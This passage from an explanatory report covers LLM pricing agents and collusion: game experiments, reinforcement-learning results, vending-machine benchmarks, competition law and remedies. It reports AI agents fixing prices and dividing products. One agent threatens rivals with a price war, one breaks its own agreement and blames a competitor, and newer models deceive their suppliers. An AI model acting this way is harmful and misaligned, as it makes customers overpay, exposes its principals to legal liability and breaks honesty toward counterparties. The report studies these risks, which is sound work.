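| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 3% | 15% |

The competitive price falls because a seller that raises its price has more rivals to lose customers to. The monopoly price rises because customers with more products to choose from are less likely to buy nothing, so a single owner of all the products could charge more.

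The three agents therefore reached the full monopoly price, while the two agents got only about 73% of the way from the competitive price to their monopoly price. The monopoly price is higher with three agents, which accounts for 8 cents of the 20-cent difference between $1.80 and $2.00. Keppo and colleagues don't explain the rest. The three agents may have settled on $2.00 without communicating because it is a round number and twice the sellers' cost of $1. One agent wrote that $2.00 was optimal because it matched what competitors were charging. Running the market again with a cost of, say, $1.37 would show whether the agents were looking for the monopoly price or a round number.

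With five sellers, prices never settled, and Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion failed to emerge. But customers were still paying too much. The lowest of the five final prices, $1.51, was about a quarter of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and the average must have been higher.

Impatience can't explain the lower prices. Sustaining the monopoly price in this market requires a discount factor (*δ*) of about 0.39 with two sellers, 0.49 with three, 0.56 with four and 0.62 with five, and the agents' prompts set it at 0.95. Five such agents could have kept the price at $2.10 if each had expected the others to retaliate against a price cut. Keppo and colleagues think prices were lower because the agents were unsure what the others would do, and the agents' notes do become more defensive as the market grows. The rule for ending a run is also harder for five sellers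 to meet, because all their prices have to stay within 5% of each other.

### Mixing algorithms and model sizes

Keppo and colleagues also paired a patient LLM agent with a Q-learning program that had already trained against another Q-learner. Prices never settled within 1,000 periods. The LLM agent would hold a price and write that it wanted to encourage stability, while the Q-learner kept switching between prices.

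The final price, again the lower of the two sellers' prices, was $1.51 (2% above the benchmark) when the Q-learner had stopped learning and $1.58 (8% above) when it was still learning. Keppo and colleagues say that mixing algorithms disrupts coordination entirely. Mixing did prevent stable prices, but the 8% markup is about as high as that of the pair with unequal data, whose prices did settle.

Pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly helped customers. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion and 14 billion parameters settled at $1.78, almost the same price as two large models, but took 458 periods to get there instead of 195. The larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented and eventually followed. This was a narrow test of diversity, though, because both models come from the same family.

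When Keppo and colleagues repeated the main tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient agents settled at $2.31, far above the monopoly price of $1.92. At $2.31 each seller makes about $24 a period, barely more than the $22 it would make under ordinary competition and well below the $34 it would make at the monopoly price. Keppo and colleagues describe this result as stronger collusion because the price is 57% above the benchmark. When one of the agents was myopic, the average price fell to $2.00. Each seller would make about $33 at that price, so the change that is supposed to have weakened collusion would have raised both sellers' profits.

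Two copies of GPT-5-mini charged $1.05 and made about $2 each, although their only goal was immediate profit. The model seems to have been bad at finding the right price, whether higher or lower.

### Forcing one seller to cheat

Sellers can also reach high prices by mistake, with no threat of punishment keeping them high, as Calvano and colleagues recognised. Tran and Yu (2026) argue in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that telling such cases apart from collusion means finding out how a seller would have responded to a price cut that never happened.

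Their test starts with a running market in which both agents charge, say, $1.81. The researchers copy the whole market, including each agent's records and notes. In the copy, they replace one agent's next price with $1.63, a 10% cut. They then run both versions for several periods and compare them.

In the original, the other seller still charges $1.81. If it charges $1.63 in the copy, it has matched the whole cut, and its response is 1. If it stays at $1.81, its response is 0. A response above 0 doesn't prove punishment, because a seller that cares only about today's profit should also lower its price somewhat when a competitor does. In this market, such a seller would match 0.29 to 0.44 of the cut, so a response has to exceed that to count as punishment. The cut should also lose money for the agent that made it, once later periods are included.

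Tran and Yu gave both versions the same random numbers so that they wouldn't diverge by chance. When nobody cheated, the versions' answers agreed in 94% to 98% of cases for models they ran themselves, but in only 23% to 45% for models they reached through OpenAI's service. The lower agreement makes the OpenAI results noisier but shouldn't bias them.

The researchers also multiplied all prices and costs by ten. Sellers that understand their market should then charge ten times as much, whether they are competing or colluding. One small model had learned to charge 50 cents more than its cost. When its cost was $1, this gave a price of $1.50, close to the competitive price of about $1.47. When its cost rose to $10, it charged $10.50, although the competitive price was now $14.73.

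Tran and Yu checked that the test detects real punishment by running it on the Q-learning programs that Calvano and colleagues had studied. The programs responded to a cheater by cutting their price 1.3 times as much as the cheater had, and cheating lost money. The test could still miss an agent that ignores a single price cut but retaliates against a long series of them.

The results also raise doubts about an easier way to test for punishment. Fish and colleagues looked at whether an agent's price tended to follow its competitor's previous price, and took this pattern as consistent with punishment. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, that they had told to consider only the current period, even though a seller with no interest in the future has no reason to punish a competitor.

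### Holding back in a trading market

Besides the pricing game, Tran and Yu used a model of share trading that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In each period, two informed traders privately learn what an asset is worth, while other people place random orders. A market maker sees only the total of all the orders and sets a higher price when there is more buying.

Suppose both informed traders know that a share is worth $1 more than usual. If each buys 71 shares, the competitive amount, the price typically rises by about 67 cents, so each trader makes 33 cents a share, or $23.60 in total. If each buys only 53, the price rises by 50 cents and each makes $26.50. This is the cartel outcome, which the traders reach by buying fewer shares rather than by keeping a price high. But if one trader buys 80 while the other buys 53, the first makes about $30 and the second about $20.

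The cheater has bought 27 more shares than agreed, but the random orders typically raise or lower the total by about 100, so the other trader can't tell from the total whether anyone cheated.

None of the LLM traders punished a cheater unless the researchers had told them to, even when they could see each other's orders. Some still appeared to collude. Two agents using Alibaba's Qwen3-8B each ordered about 80 shares in a market with few random orders, where the competitive amount was 35. In a busy market they each ordered about 93, where the competitive amount was 141 and the cartel amount was 106. The agents hardly adjusted to the market, so their orders alone made them look like reckless competitors in the first market and extreme colluders in the second.

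Q-learning programs also traded cautiously in the trading market. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, reported on Wharton research into such bots. In Tran and Yu's version, the programs went 86% of the way from competitive trading to the cartel, yet neither responded when the other cheated, and cheating was profitable. A large order sometimes loses money because it coincides with unlucky random orders. The program may then stop placing large orders for good, so it trades cautiously even when there is no cartel to protect.

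### What reinforcement learning changed

Reinforcement learning trains a model by making actions that earned more reward more likely. Tran and Yu used it to train Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, in the pricing game against different opponents. Before training, the model charged far more than the monopoly price and did not respond to its competitor.

An AI seller trained against a copy of itself learned to set its price 50 cents above its cost. That price was close to the competitive one, and the AI still ignored the other seller.

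The model was trained against an opponent that always copied its last price, so undercutting was pointless and the model learned to keep its price high. When two copies of the trained model competed, each charged $2.00 and made about one and a half times the competitive profit. But the copies had learned only to avoid punishment for cutting prices, not to punish a cut themselves. When the researchers forced either copy to cut its price, the other did not respond, and a 10% cut was profitable.

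A third opponent regularly undercut the monopoly price by 10% to 25%, and the model learned to copy those cuts. When two copies of this model met, they also charged $2.00 and made almost the same profit as the pair that never retaliated. Unlike that pair, each copy matched a 10% cut in full, and the cut lost money. An investigator who saw only prices and profits could not have told the two pairs apart.

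The model had learned this from being cheated, without being trained to run a cartel. The result is fragile, though. Only four of nine training runs produced pairs that enforced their high price this way, and a cut of up to 5% raised a seller's profit even when the other copy matched it. Since $2.00 is slightly above the monopoly price, a small matched cut brings both sellers closer to the most profitable price.

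A price war would have worked better against this opponent, because a low enough price stopped it from cheating for ten periods. None of the LLMs discovered this without help. The training method compares several attempts and favours the better ones, so it can't reward a tactic the model hardly ever tries. In each of the nine training runs, the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 opportunities. When the researchers forced it to start one in a tenth of cases, it learned to do so in all four runs, but mostly in situations like those in training. Q-learning programs, which try every price, discovered the tactic in 49 of 50 runs but needed thirty times as much experience.

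Among the nine prompted LLMs that set prices without any such training, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished a competitor's price cut. It matched a 10% cut almost exactly, but reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions, and its average profit wasn't significantly above the competitive level. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some open models also mentioned them, in up to 16% of responses, but did nothing when undercut.

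This weakens the fragility study's explanation of why mixed pairs charge less, which depends on retaliation. Keppo and colleagues quote agents that aimed to avoid price wars, but they never forced an agent to cheat, so it isn't clear that their patient agents would have punished cheating. They anticipate this objection, arguing that the price harms customers whatever the reasoning behind it. That is a fair point about harm, but it doesn't show that the agents would have retaliated.

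### Sellers that can send messages

Agents that can only watch each other's prices have to guess what the others intend. If they can exchange messages, they can suggest a price, promise to keep to it and threaten any agent that doesn't. Messages can also turn tacit collusion into explicit collusion, a distinction that matters a great deal in law.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), LLM agents play industrial companies that buy and sell metal in a market. If a buyer bids $94 and a seller asks $92, they trade at $93. Each seller can send one message a round to all the other sellers, and the researchers also ran the market without messages for comparison. The buyers are agents too, whereas the pricing games so far used a formula in place of customers. If the sellers agreed to ask at least $96, they would therefore need buyers willing to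 raise their bids.

A forum post, *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, describes eight-round auctions in which every model tested used the message channel to agree on minimum prices, although nothing in the prompts suggested it. In the simplest theory, a cartel should fail if the agents know the auction will end after eight rounds. Nobody can be punished after the last round, so everyone breaks the agreement in it. Keeping to the agreement in the seventh round is then pointless too, and so on back to the first. People don't always follow this logic either, and language models learned from what people wrote.

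Exchanging messages doesn't always change how agents act. Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B agents exchange one message per period in the trading market. The agents proposed acting together in about four in five messages but never made a threat, and they still did nothing when one of them cheated.

Competitors can also collude by dividing the market, and Tran and Yu cite a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues in which LLM agents did this. Suppose two neighbouring vending machines can both sell water and cola, and each drink earns $4 a day between them if both stock it, or $10 if only one does. If both machines sell both drinks, each owner makes $4 a day. If one sells only water and the other only cola, each owner makes $10.

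An agreement to divide products between vending machines is easier to enforce than an agreed price. The owners don't have to settle on a number or adjust it when costs change, and if the cola machine starts selling water, the breach is obvious.

### Rival vending machines

The most detailed evidence about agents that talk to each other comes from Andon Labs, the company behind the simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and tries to end with as much money as possible. In the multi-agent version, called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email each other and trade goods, and customers nearly always choose the cheapest drink.

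The willingness to collude changed a lot over 2026.

| Report | Models in the Arena | Games | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Fable 5 proposed them all, Opus 4.8 accepted some, GPT-5.5 accepted none |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | All three took part, Opus 5 in every game |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | None |

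Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) describes one agreement under which Opus 4.8 raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. The model also threatened competitors that strayed from the agreed price, telling one that it and an ally had far larger reserves for a price war. The trading agents' messages contained no such threats. Opus 4.8 once turned down another proposal because it was risky and probably against the rules. Andon Labs thinks the model was more worried about consequences than about ethics.

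According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing the practice under the name "market stabilization". In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance about one time in ten with so few runs. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude, but a larger share of its emails were also about coordination.

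The July games show how such agreements break down. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost the sellers $1.50. As soon as the others agreed, it dropped its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the $2.14 the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified.

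Breaking the agreement was very tempting because the drinks were identical. If 30 customers a day split evenly between three machines, each owner makes 10 × $0.65 = $6.50. An owner who charges a cent less gets all 30 customers and makes 30 × $0.64 = $19.20. The punishment was also mild, since Opus 5 only matched the cut and both machines kept selling at 64 cents above cost. If the two kept undercutting each other by one cent a day, the price would take more than two months to fall to $1.50.

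TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 had noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later proposed setting minimum prices and dividing up products.

The agent also found a less damaging way than a price war to control its competitors' prices. It sold them goods wholesale and offered discounts only if they kept their retail prices where it wanted them. Withdrawing a discount hurts only the competitor that disobeyed, while a price war also hurts the seller that starts it and the competitors that complied.

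In September, none of the three models colluded, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), though all three deceived their suppliers. This may mean that developers have trained newer models to avoid cartels, but it is hard to be sure from four games in which all the participants changed at once. An agreement also needs at least two willing sellers, so if nobody proposes one, a model that would have accepted looks the same as one that would have refused.

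The models often identified their setting as a simulation, and some used this to justify their behavior. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers see the benchmark more as a source of individual observations than as a basis for ranking models by honesty. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doesn't think the artificial setting is a reason to dismiss the results. He argues that people can generally tell a game from real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models can.

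### Whether sharing a model helps

Copies of one model are likely to reason alike, so they may settle on the same price without discussing it. They may also share a tendency that happens to support high prices. For example, Tran and Yu's model that matched price cuts could enforce a cartel when both sellers used it. Two competing firms could end up in that position if they bought the same product.

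But sharing a model isn't enough to sustain collusion. The same small model, trained against its own copy, ended up near the competitive price. In two of the nine runs with the cheating opponent, the trained copies undercut each other into a price war.

A shared model isn't necessary either. Agrawal and colleagues found that groups of sellers with different models were sometimes at least as prone to collude as groups with one. In the July vending games, the agreement on $2.15 involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the agents didn't know which models they were dealing with. In June, the only models that colluded were both Anthropic's. This might be because models from one developer collude more readily with each other, or just because GPT-5.5 wouldn't collude with any model.

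Shared models probably matter most when agents can't communicate. Two copies of a model may both think of a price of $2.00, whereas agents that can send messages can propose it. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, the difference between an LLM and a Q-learner mattered because the two couldn't explain themselves to each other. Similar goals and equal access to data also mattered, in tests where every agent used the same model. Requiring competitors to buy from different AI companies might therefore do little to prevent collusion if their agents all had the same instructions and price feed.

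### How close real markets come

Collusion held best in the pricing game when two or three patient sellers could see each other's prices. Most firms are patient enough in principle, but an agent's goal comes from its prompt. A shop that tells its agent to clear the stock by Friday makes it impatient, even if the owner is planning for next year. Sellers also differ in what data they can get. Keppo and colleagues note that the market research company NielsenIQ sells detailed prices to premium clients and only broad averages to others. This uneven access makes collusion harder, but the protection disappears where a supplier pools competitors' private data. That was the concern behind the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents.

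Changing costs could also make collusion harder to sustain. In the laboratory, a price cut could only be an attempt to undercut the other agents. A real competitor may cut its price because its costs have fallen, and an agent that retaliates every time would start many pointless price wars.

The vending games also assume that competitors' agents can write to each other, which is uncommon today. A program that only sets prices can't exchange messages, but a purchasing or sales agent can, and some firms buy from companies they also compete with. Opus 5's conditional discounts would be easiest to copy in dealings between such firms.

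Two petrol stations on the same road come close to several of the laboratory conditions. They sell nearly identical fuel, can read each other's prices and will both be there next year. In the German evidence, margins rose most where every local station had adopted pricing software. Forty lamp sellers on an online marketplace, some of them clearing stock and others just starting out, are much further from the laboratory conditions. They would come closer if most of them rented their pricing agent from the same supplier and gave it their sales data.

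## Who answers for agents' deals, and how collusion might be prevented

When the vending machines' agents agreed on a minimum price, no real customer overpaid. If the agents of two real firms did the same, the firms could face a lawsuit over messages that nobody at either firm had read. A court would have to decide whether to treat those messages as the firms' own acts. The same question comes up with honest deals, such as the sale of a desk.

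### When an agent's deal binds its principal

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It lets two "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. E-SIGN, a federal law from 2000, adds that a contract isn't invalid just because software formed it, as long as the software's actions are legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The drafters were thinking of programs that reorder stock, but their definition of an electronic agent fits an LLM agent too.

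Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* asks what legal status the Project Deal agreements had, since no human signed off on them. Under these laws, the lack of human sign-off probably wouldn't undo such a sale. It is less clear what happens when an agent goes beyond what its principal wanted.

Whether a human agent's deal binds the principal depends on the agent's actual and apparent authority. Actual authority is what the principal has allowed the agent to do, and apparent authority is what the principal has led the other side to believe the agent may do. In the earlier server hardware example, a company lowered its agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000, but the agent never checked the limit again. Suppose the agent then agreed to pay $16,000. If the company had shown the supplier a document authorising $20,000 and never mentioned the change, it would probably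 have to pay. If the supplier knew about the new limit, it couldn't rely on the old one.

French law has similar rules on what it calls a mandate. As Clubic explains, the Civil Code has since 1804 let one person authorize another to act in their name, but only within the limits of that power. An AI agent isn't a person, so courts may apply these rules only by analogy. They could instead treat everything the agent writes as coming directly from the company. That would weaken the company's position, because it could no longer argue that somebody else had exceeded their authority and would have to argue that the deal was a mistake.

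In 2020 Singapore's highest court ruled on a dispute over trades made by computer programs. One program had sold the cryptocurrency ether to other traders' accounts at roughly 250 times the market price, and the exchange had reversed the trades. The court ruled against the exchange. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, it looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. That test works for a program with fixed rules, but no programmer chooses the price an LLM agent offers, so a court might have to look instead at the prompt or at what the principal did after seeing the deal.

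### What Anthropic asked the lawyers

Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome for the other side, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which relays the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (18 October 2026). The company is also considering how often an agent should ask its user for guidance. The information comes from people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment.

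One idea is a digitally signed document that verifies the user's instructions and goals, and the rules the agent must follow. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* compares this to a power of attorney. Such a document could settle the dispute over the servers if it expired after a day, or if the supplier had to check that it was still valid before closing the deal. But a supplier who can see that the agent may spend up to $20,000 also knows how much to ask for. A safer version would let the supplier check whether a particular price was within the agent's authority and get only a yes or no.

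Loyalty and fairness are harder to write into a document. A lawyer must not lie to the other side but doesn't have to give them half the gains. If Anthropic designed agents to make concessions for the group's benefit, as Ana's agent could in the hypothetical book swap, it should at least tell the agents' users.

Human representatives already have duties of this kind. Realtid reports that Anthropic's study of the book swap compares AI agents to American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price and pass licensing exams. The study suggests that agents may need a similar certificate, and a test of whether they have understood their clients. Setting the pass mark could be difficult. The agents in the book swap knew their owners' tastes only roughly, which might be good enough for trading paperbacks but surely not for negotiating leases.

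Older laws cover, at least in outline, how AI agents make contracts, so Anthropic slightly overstated the gap when it wrote after Project Deal that the legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". The statement is more accurate about loyalty, because a company that supplies a shopping agent doesn't automatically owe its user the duties a broker owes a client.

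### Why competition law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. European Union law bans agreements between companies that restrict competition, and also "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. A shop that sees a competitor's price and matches it has done none of these things. Tacit collusion between two lamp shops therefore probably breaks no law, even though their customers overpay.

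This gap exists because a rule against reacting to competitors' prices would be almost impossible for a shop to follow and would also punish shops for matching price cuts. When a violation requires an agreement, managers can tell what is illegal.

Software has long been able to carry out agreements that people made. In Senate testimony, Baer (2023), a former head of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, described how two companies selling posters on Amazon grew tired of competing, met and agreed on prices. He distinguished this from cases where competitors collude through a third party's pricing algorithm, and from tacit collusion that widespread use of such algorithms makes easier. The poster case was the simplest of the three to prosecute because people had made the agreement.

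If AI agents reach a collusive agreement by exchanging messages, the evidence looks much the same as for an agreement between people, except that no person took part. The closest European precedent is probably the Eturas case of 2016, in which a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message saying that it would cap their online discounts at 3%. The EU's Court of Justice held that an agency could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice if it knew about the message and didn't object. It also held that sending the message didn't by itself prove that an agency had read it. An AI agent reads every message, but the court didn't have to decide whether a firm knows what its agent has read.

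Some lawyers would place the risk on the company using the agents. *Agentic AI*, a post by Prompers, Ford and Plötz for the law firm Linklaters, argues that a company can't escape liability by saying that an algorithm made the decision. They expect regulators to ask whether the company could reasonably have predicted or prevented the result. A reply on the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp's newsletter, apparently written by him, similarly argues that an operator has a duty to prevent collusion between communicating agents if it is foreseeable. After the vending games, a company would find it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen such collusion.

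Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, goes further and argues that the law can cover tacit collusion between algorithms, because the assumptions that justify tolerating it between people don't hold for software. The argument has some merit, since a court can't sensibly order a manager to forget what a competitor charges, but it could order a firm to change its pricing program. The court would still have to specify what the new program may do, and a ban on looking at competitors' prices could also stop the program from undercutting them.

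### RealPage and the laws on shared pricing software

The main US case so far concerns software that many competitors share. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and restated its theory in a July 2026 filing. It argues that landlords agreed with RealPage to align their prices by licensing its software and giving it their private rental data, and that they understood the likely effect. Under this theory, the landlords did not need to communicate with each other directly.

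In *Regulators Consider A New Theory On Algorithmic Coordination*, Arman Oruc, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, objects that the companies in such cases had no intent to collude. A landlord may choose a pricing tool because it is good, and a good tool will attract competitors too. This is a reasonable defence of buying the software, but a weaker one of handing over confidential rents knowing that they will shape competitors' prices.

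The court hasn't had to choose between these views, because the parties have been settling. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) presented the deal with RealPage on 24 November 2025. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, any private data RealPage uses to train its models must be at least twelve months old, and the company must remove or redesign features that limited price decreases and accept a court-appointed monitor. The department still supported the deal after considering eight public comments, and another July 2026 filing refers to the judgment as already entered.

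The landlords have been settling too. In June 2026 a judge approved a $7 million settlement between LivCor and nine states, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). On 6 July the Justice Department filed a proposed judgment against Willow Bridge.

These settlements cover pooled private data and mostly don't address tacit collusion. The July filing that mentions the RealPage judgment treats an asking rent as public if the property would give it to anyone presenting as a prospective renter. Pricing agents that monitor each other's public rents could therefore still reach high prices the way Fish and colleagues' agents did.

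Sheppard Mullin's *Collusion By Code* (2026) reports that criminal charges are also possible, according to Daniel Glad, the acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department. He said they could apply when competitors use the same tool and understand that their private data will help set each other's prices. Such an agreement could be illegal "per se", meaning that prosecutors don't have to show that it raised prices. The warning depends on what the competitors understood, so it doesn't obviously cover agents that come to an arrangement without telling anyone.

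California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and bans pressuring another business to adopt the prices such an algorithm recommends. It also makes cases easier to bring, because a complaint doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Its definition of a shared algorithm covers tools that use competitor data, with no exception for public data. If two lamp shops rent the same pricing agent, the agent could therefore meet the definition, but the shops wouldn't break this law without a conspiracy or pressure.

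Seattle and San Francisco have gone further by banning algorithmic pricing tools in housing. New York has passed a similar law, which opponents are challenging. A ban is easier to enforce than a rule against conspiracies, but it also stops landlords from using the software for ordinary forecasting.

Clubic reports that in July 2026 France's competition authority relayed a concern from several companies it had questioned that algorithmic collusion could follow if AI agents began negotiating prices with each other. The authority also called for open standards, so that no dominant company could write the rules alone.

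### Three buyers agree on a maximum price

Most discussion of collusion is about sellers, but buyers' agents could collude too. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that agrees with other buyers' agents to cap what they pay suppliers.

Suppose three furniture makers together buy 3,000 brackets a month at $10 each, and each bracket is worth $12 to them. Local workshops can make 2,400 of these for less than $9 each, but the other 600 cost $9.50 each to make. The furniture makers tell their agents to get the lowest price. The agents write to each other and agree never to pay more than $9.

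The workshops stop making the 600 expensive brackets. The furniture makers save $2,400 on the remaining 2,400 but lose the $2 they used to gain on each of the other 600, or $1,200, so they are $1,200 a month better off. The workshops lose $2,400 on the brackets they still sell and $300 on those they don't, a total of $2,700. The agreement therefore destroys $1,500 of gains from trade each month. Furniture buyers may not benefit from the cheaper brackets, because the makers now have fewer of them and will probably make fewer desks.

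US courts generally treat a bare agreement between competing buyers on the price they will pay as illegal per se, just like price-fixing by sellers. The EU also prohibits it. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* describes a case in which several buyers of ethylene, a chemical used to make plastics, coordinated their negotiating positions between 2011 and 2017 to push down a benchmark price. The European Commission fined them €260 million in 2020. The sellers then sued, and by mid-2026 they were reportedly seeking more than €10 billion.

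The furniture makers would be the obvious defendants, because they chose the agents, set their goal and kept the savings. They could argue that they never told the agents to write to anyone, but employers are often liable for what employees do in the course of their jobs, even against instructions, and it is hard to see why using software should give the makers a better excuse. If an American court awarded the workshops the $2,400 a month they lost on the brackets they sold, the law would triple it to $7,200, six times what the makers gained. On those figures alone, the arrangement would be profitable only if the chance of losing such a case was below one in six.

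Criminal charges against a purchasing manager would be harder to bring, because prosecutors would normally have to show that the manager knowingly joined the agreement. A manager who never saw the agents' messages did not knowingly join it, but prosecutors would have a much stronger case against one who saw them and left the agents running.

PYMNTS also expects a separate dispute between the company and its AI supplier over who should have prevented the agreement. The outcome would depend on their contract and on what each could control. The supplier trained the model, while the furniture maker wrote the prompt and let the agent send messages to other buyers. RealPage was a defendant because it allegedly ran a system built on the landlords' private data. A developer whose model three furniture makers happened to choose is in a very different position from RealPage, unless it also collected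 their price limits and used them for all three.

If the agents never exchanged a message, there would be no agreement to prosecute. Each might still learn that workshops accept $9 when it refuses to pay more, and that the other makers also stop at $9. The workshops would still lose $2,700, and 600 fewer brackets would be made.

### Why private bargains leave less evidence

The German petrol study was possible because petrol prices are public. PYMNTS's *When Two AI Agents Talk* summarises an argument that bargaining between agents leaves no comparable evidence. Agents could reach a cartel-like result in private exchanges that nobody records and people might not be able to read.

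In the bracket example, a workshop sees only that three customers refuse to go above $9. The customers may have agreed on that limit, but they may also have the same budget or use copies of one model that all arrive at $9. The workshop could learn more by sharing information with other workshops, but that might itself look like collusion. Its best option is probably to complain to a competition authority, which can demand records from all three makers.

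The most useful evidence would be in the makers' logs. A message between the agents would appear in at least two companies' logs, so one company couldn't hide it by deleting its copy. But if none of them keeps logs, there may be no record of the messages, and a company that worries about its agents has a reason not to keep logs.

Competition authorities already offer lenient treatment, often full immunity from fines, to the first member of a cartel that confesses, which makes records valuable to the company that holds them. A furniture maker that found the messages in its log could report them before the others did. However, immunity doesn't stop private claims. The Commission spared Westlake a fine in the ethylene case because it had revealed the cartel, but according to Mondaq, the company faced 14 lawsuits by February 2026, and the claims in some of them came to more than €8.7 billion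 plus interest.

### Keeping rivals' agents from talking

The simplest way to guard against agents colluding by message is to stop them from messaging competitors. An agent that buys brackets for a furniture maker has to write to workshops, but rarely to other furniture makers. Software outside the model can block those messages, just as it can block a payment above a spending limit.

This would probably work against the plainest cases and costs little. It fails where competitors have good reasons to talk. Chemical companies swap products with each other and sometimes buy jointly, and Mondaq's article warns that fear of buyer-cartel claims could discourage such arrangements even when they help customers. Such a firm could route its agent's messages to competitors through a person, but that would bring back some of the waiting that agents were supposed to remove.

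Blocking messages also does nothing about tacit collusion. For that, researchers have tried changing what the agents read and what they earn.

### A warning, a penalty and an extra seller

After repeating Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, Garra tested three remedies. The first was a warning in the prompt that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices "may trigger intervention or penalties". The second reduced the profit of sellers that overcharged, without telling them why. The third added another seller, a simple program that picked a random price between about $1.43 and $1.52 each period.

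The table shows the results for agents with the profit wording, which had led to higher prices. The index works like the earlier profit-gain index, but uses prices instead of profits.

| Remedy | Average price | Competitive price | Index | Runs above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.47 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.47 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty | $1.51 | $1.47 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
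| Random seller | $1.33 | $1.39 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

A warning is easy to add, and it removed more than half of the excess. But six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price, and a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to put the warning in its prompt. With the undercutting wording, average prices rose slightly when Garra added the warning, from $1.40 to $1.45, though with seven runs of each kind, that could easily be chance.

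The penalty worked better, but its formula shows why it might not always. Each period, the experiment's software estimates the chance of detection, which rises the further prices have been above the competitive level over the last 25 periods. It also keeps a running total of damages for each seller, equal to 90% of the previous total plus 15% of the new overcharge. If the overcharge stays the same, the total settles at 0.15/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5 times one period's overcharge. The penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by this total.

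If both sellers hold their price at $1.73, each overcharges its customers by about $11 a period, and its damages settle at about $16.50. The chance of detection is about 31%, so the expected penalty is about $5, which leaves each seller about $26 of its $31 profit. At the monopoly price of $1.92, the expected penalty is about $16, which leaves $17, less than the $22 each seller would make by competing.

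The penalty therefore makes full monopoly pricing not worthwhile, but a price of $1.73 still earns more than competing. Two sellers who coordinated perfectly would choose about $1.65 and keep about $27 each. The agents ended at $1.51, perhaps because they didn't find the $1.65 price or couldn't hold it. A more capable pair might do both, so a regulator couldn't assume that the same penalty would work on every model. A higher penalty would help, but Garra chose its strength by judgement and doesn't claim it is the best.

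A real regulator would also have to know the competitive price. In the experiment, a formula gives that price, but a real shop's costs and demand change all the time. If the cost of lamps rose by 20% and the regulator didn't notice, it would penalise honest sellers. The penalty also applies to high prices even when sellers have no agreement, so most competition authorities would need a new law before they could use it.

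Adding the random seller lowered prices the most, though part of the fall came simply from having an extra seller, which lowers the competitive price from $1.47 to $1.39. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, prices were higher with a third seller. That seller was another patient LLM agent that could settle on a high price along with the others. Garra's third seller ignored what the others charged, so their pricing couldn't influence it to keep prices up.

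Someone would have to run this extra seller with real goods and cover any losses. That cost would be easiest to justify in a market with two sellers and no prospect of a third, such as petrol on a remote road. Garra also doubts that prices below the competitive level are the right target, because they may put too much pressure on sellers.

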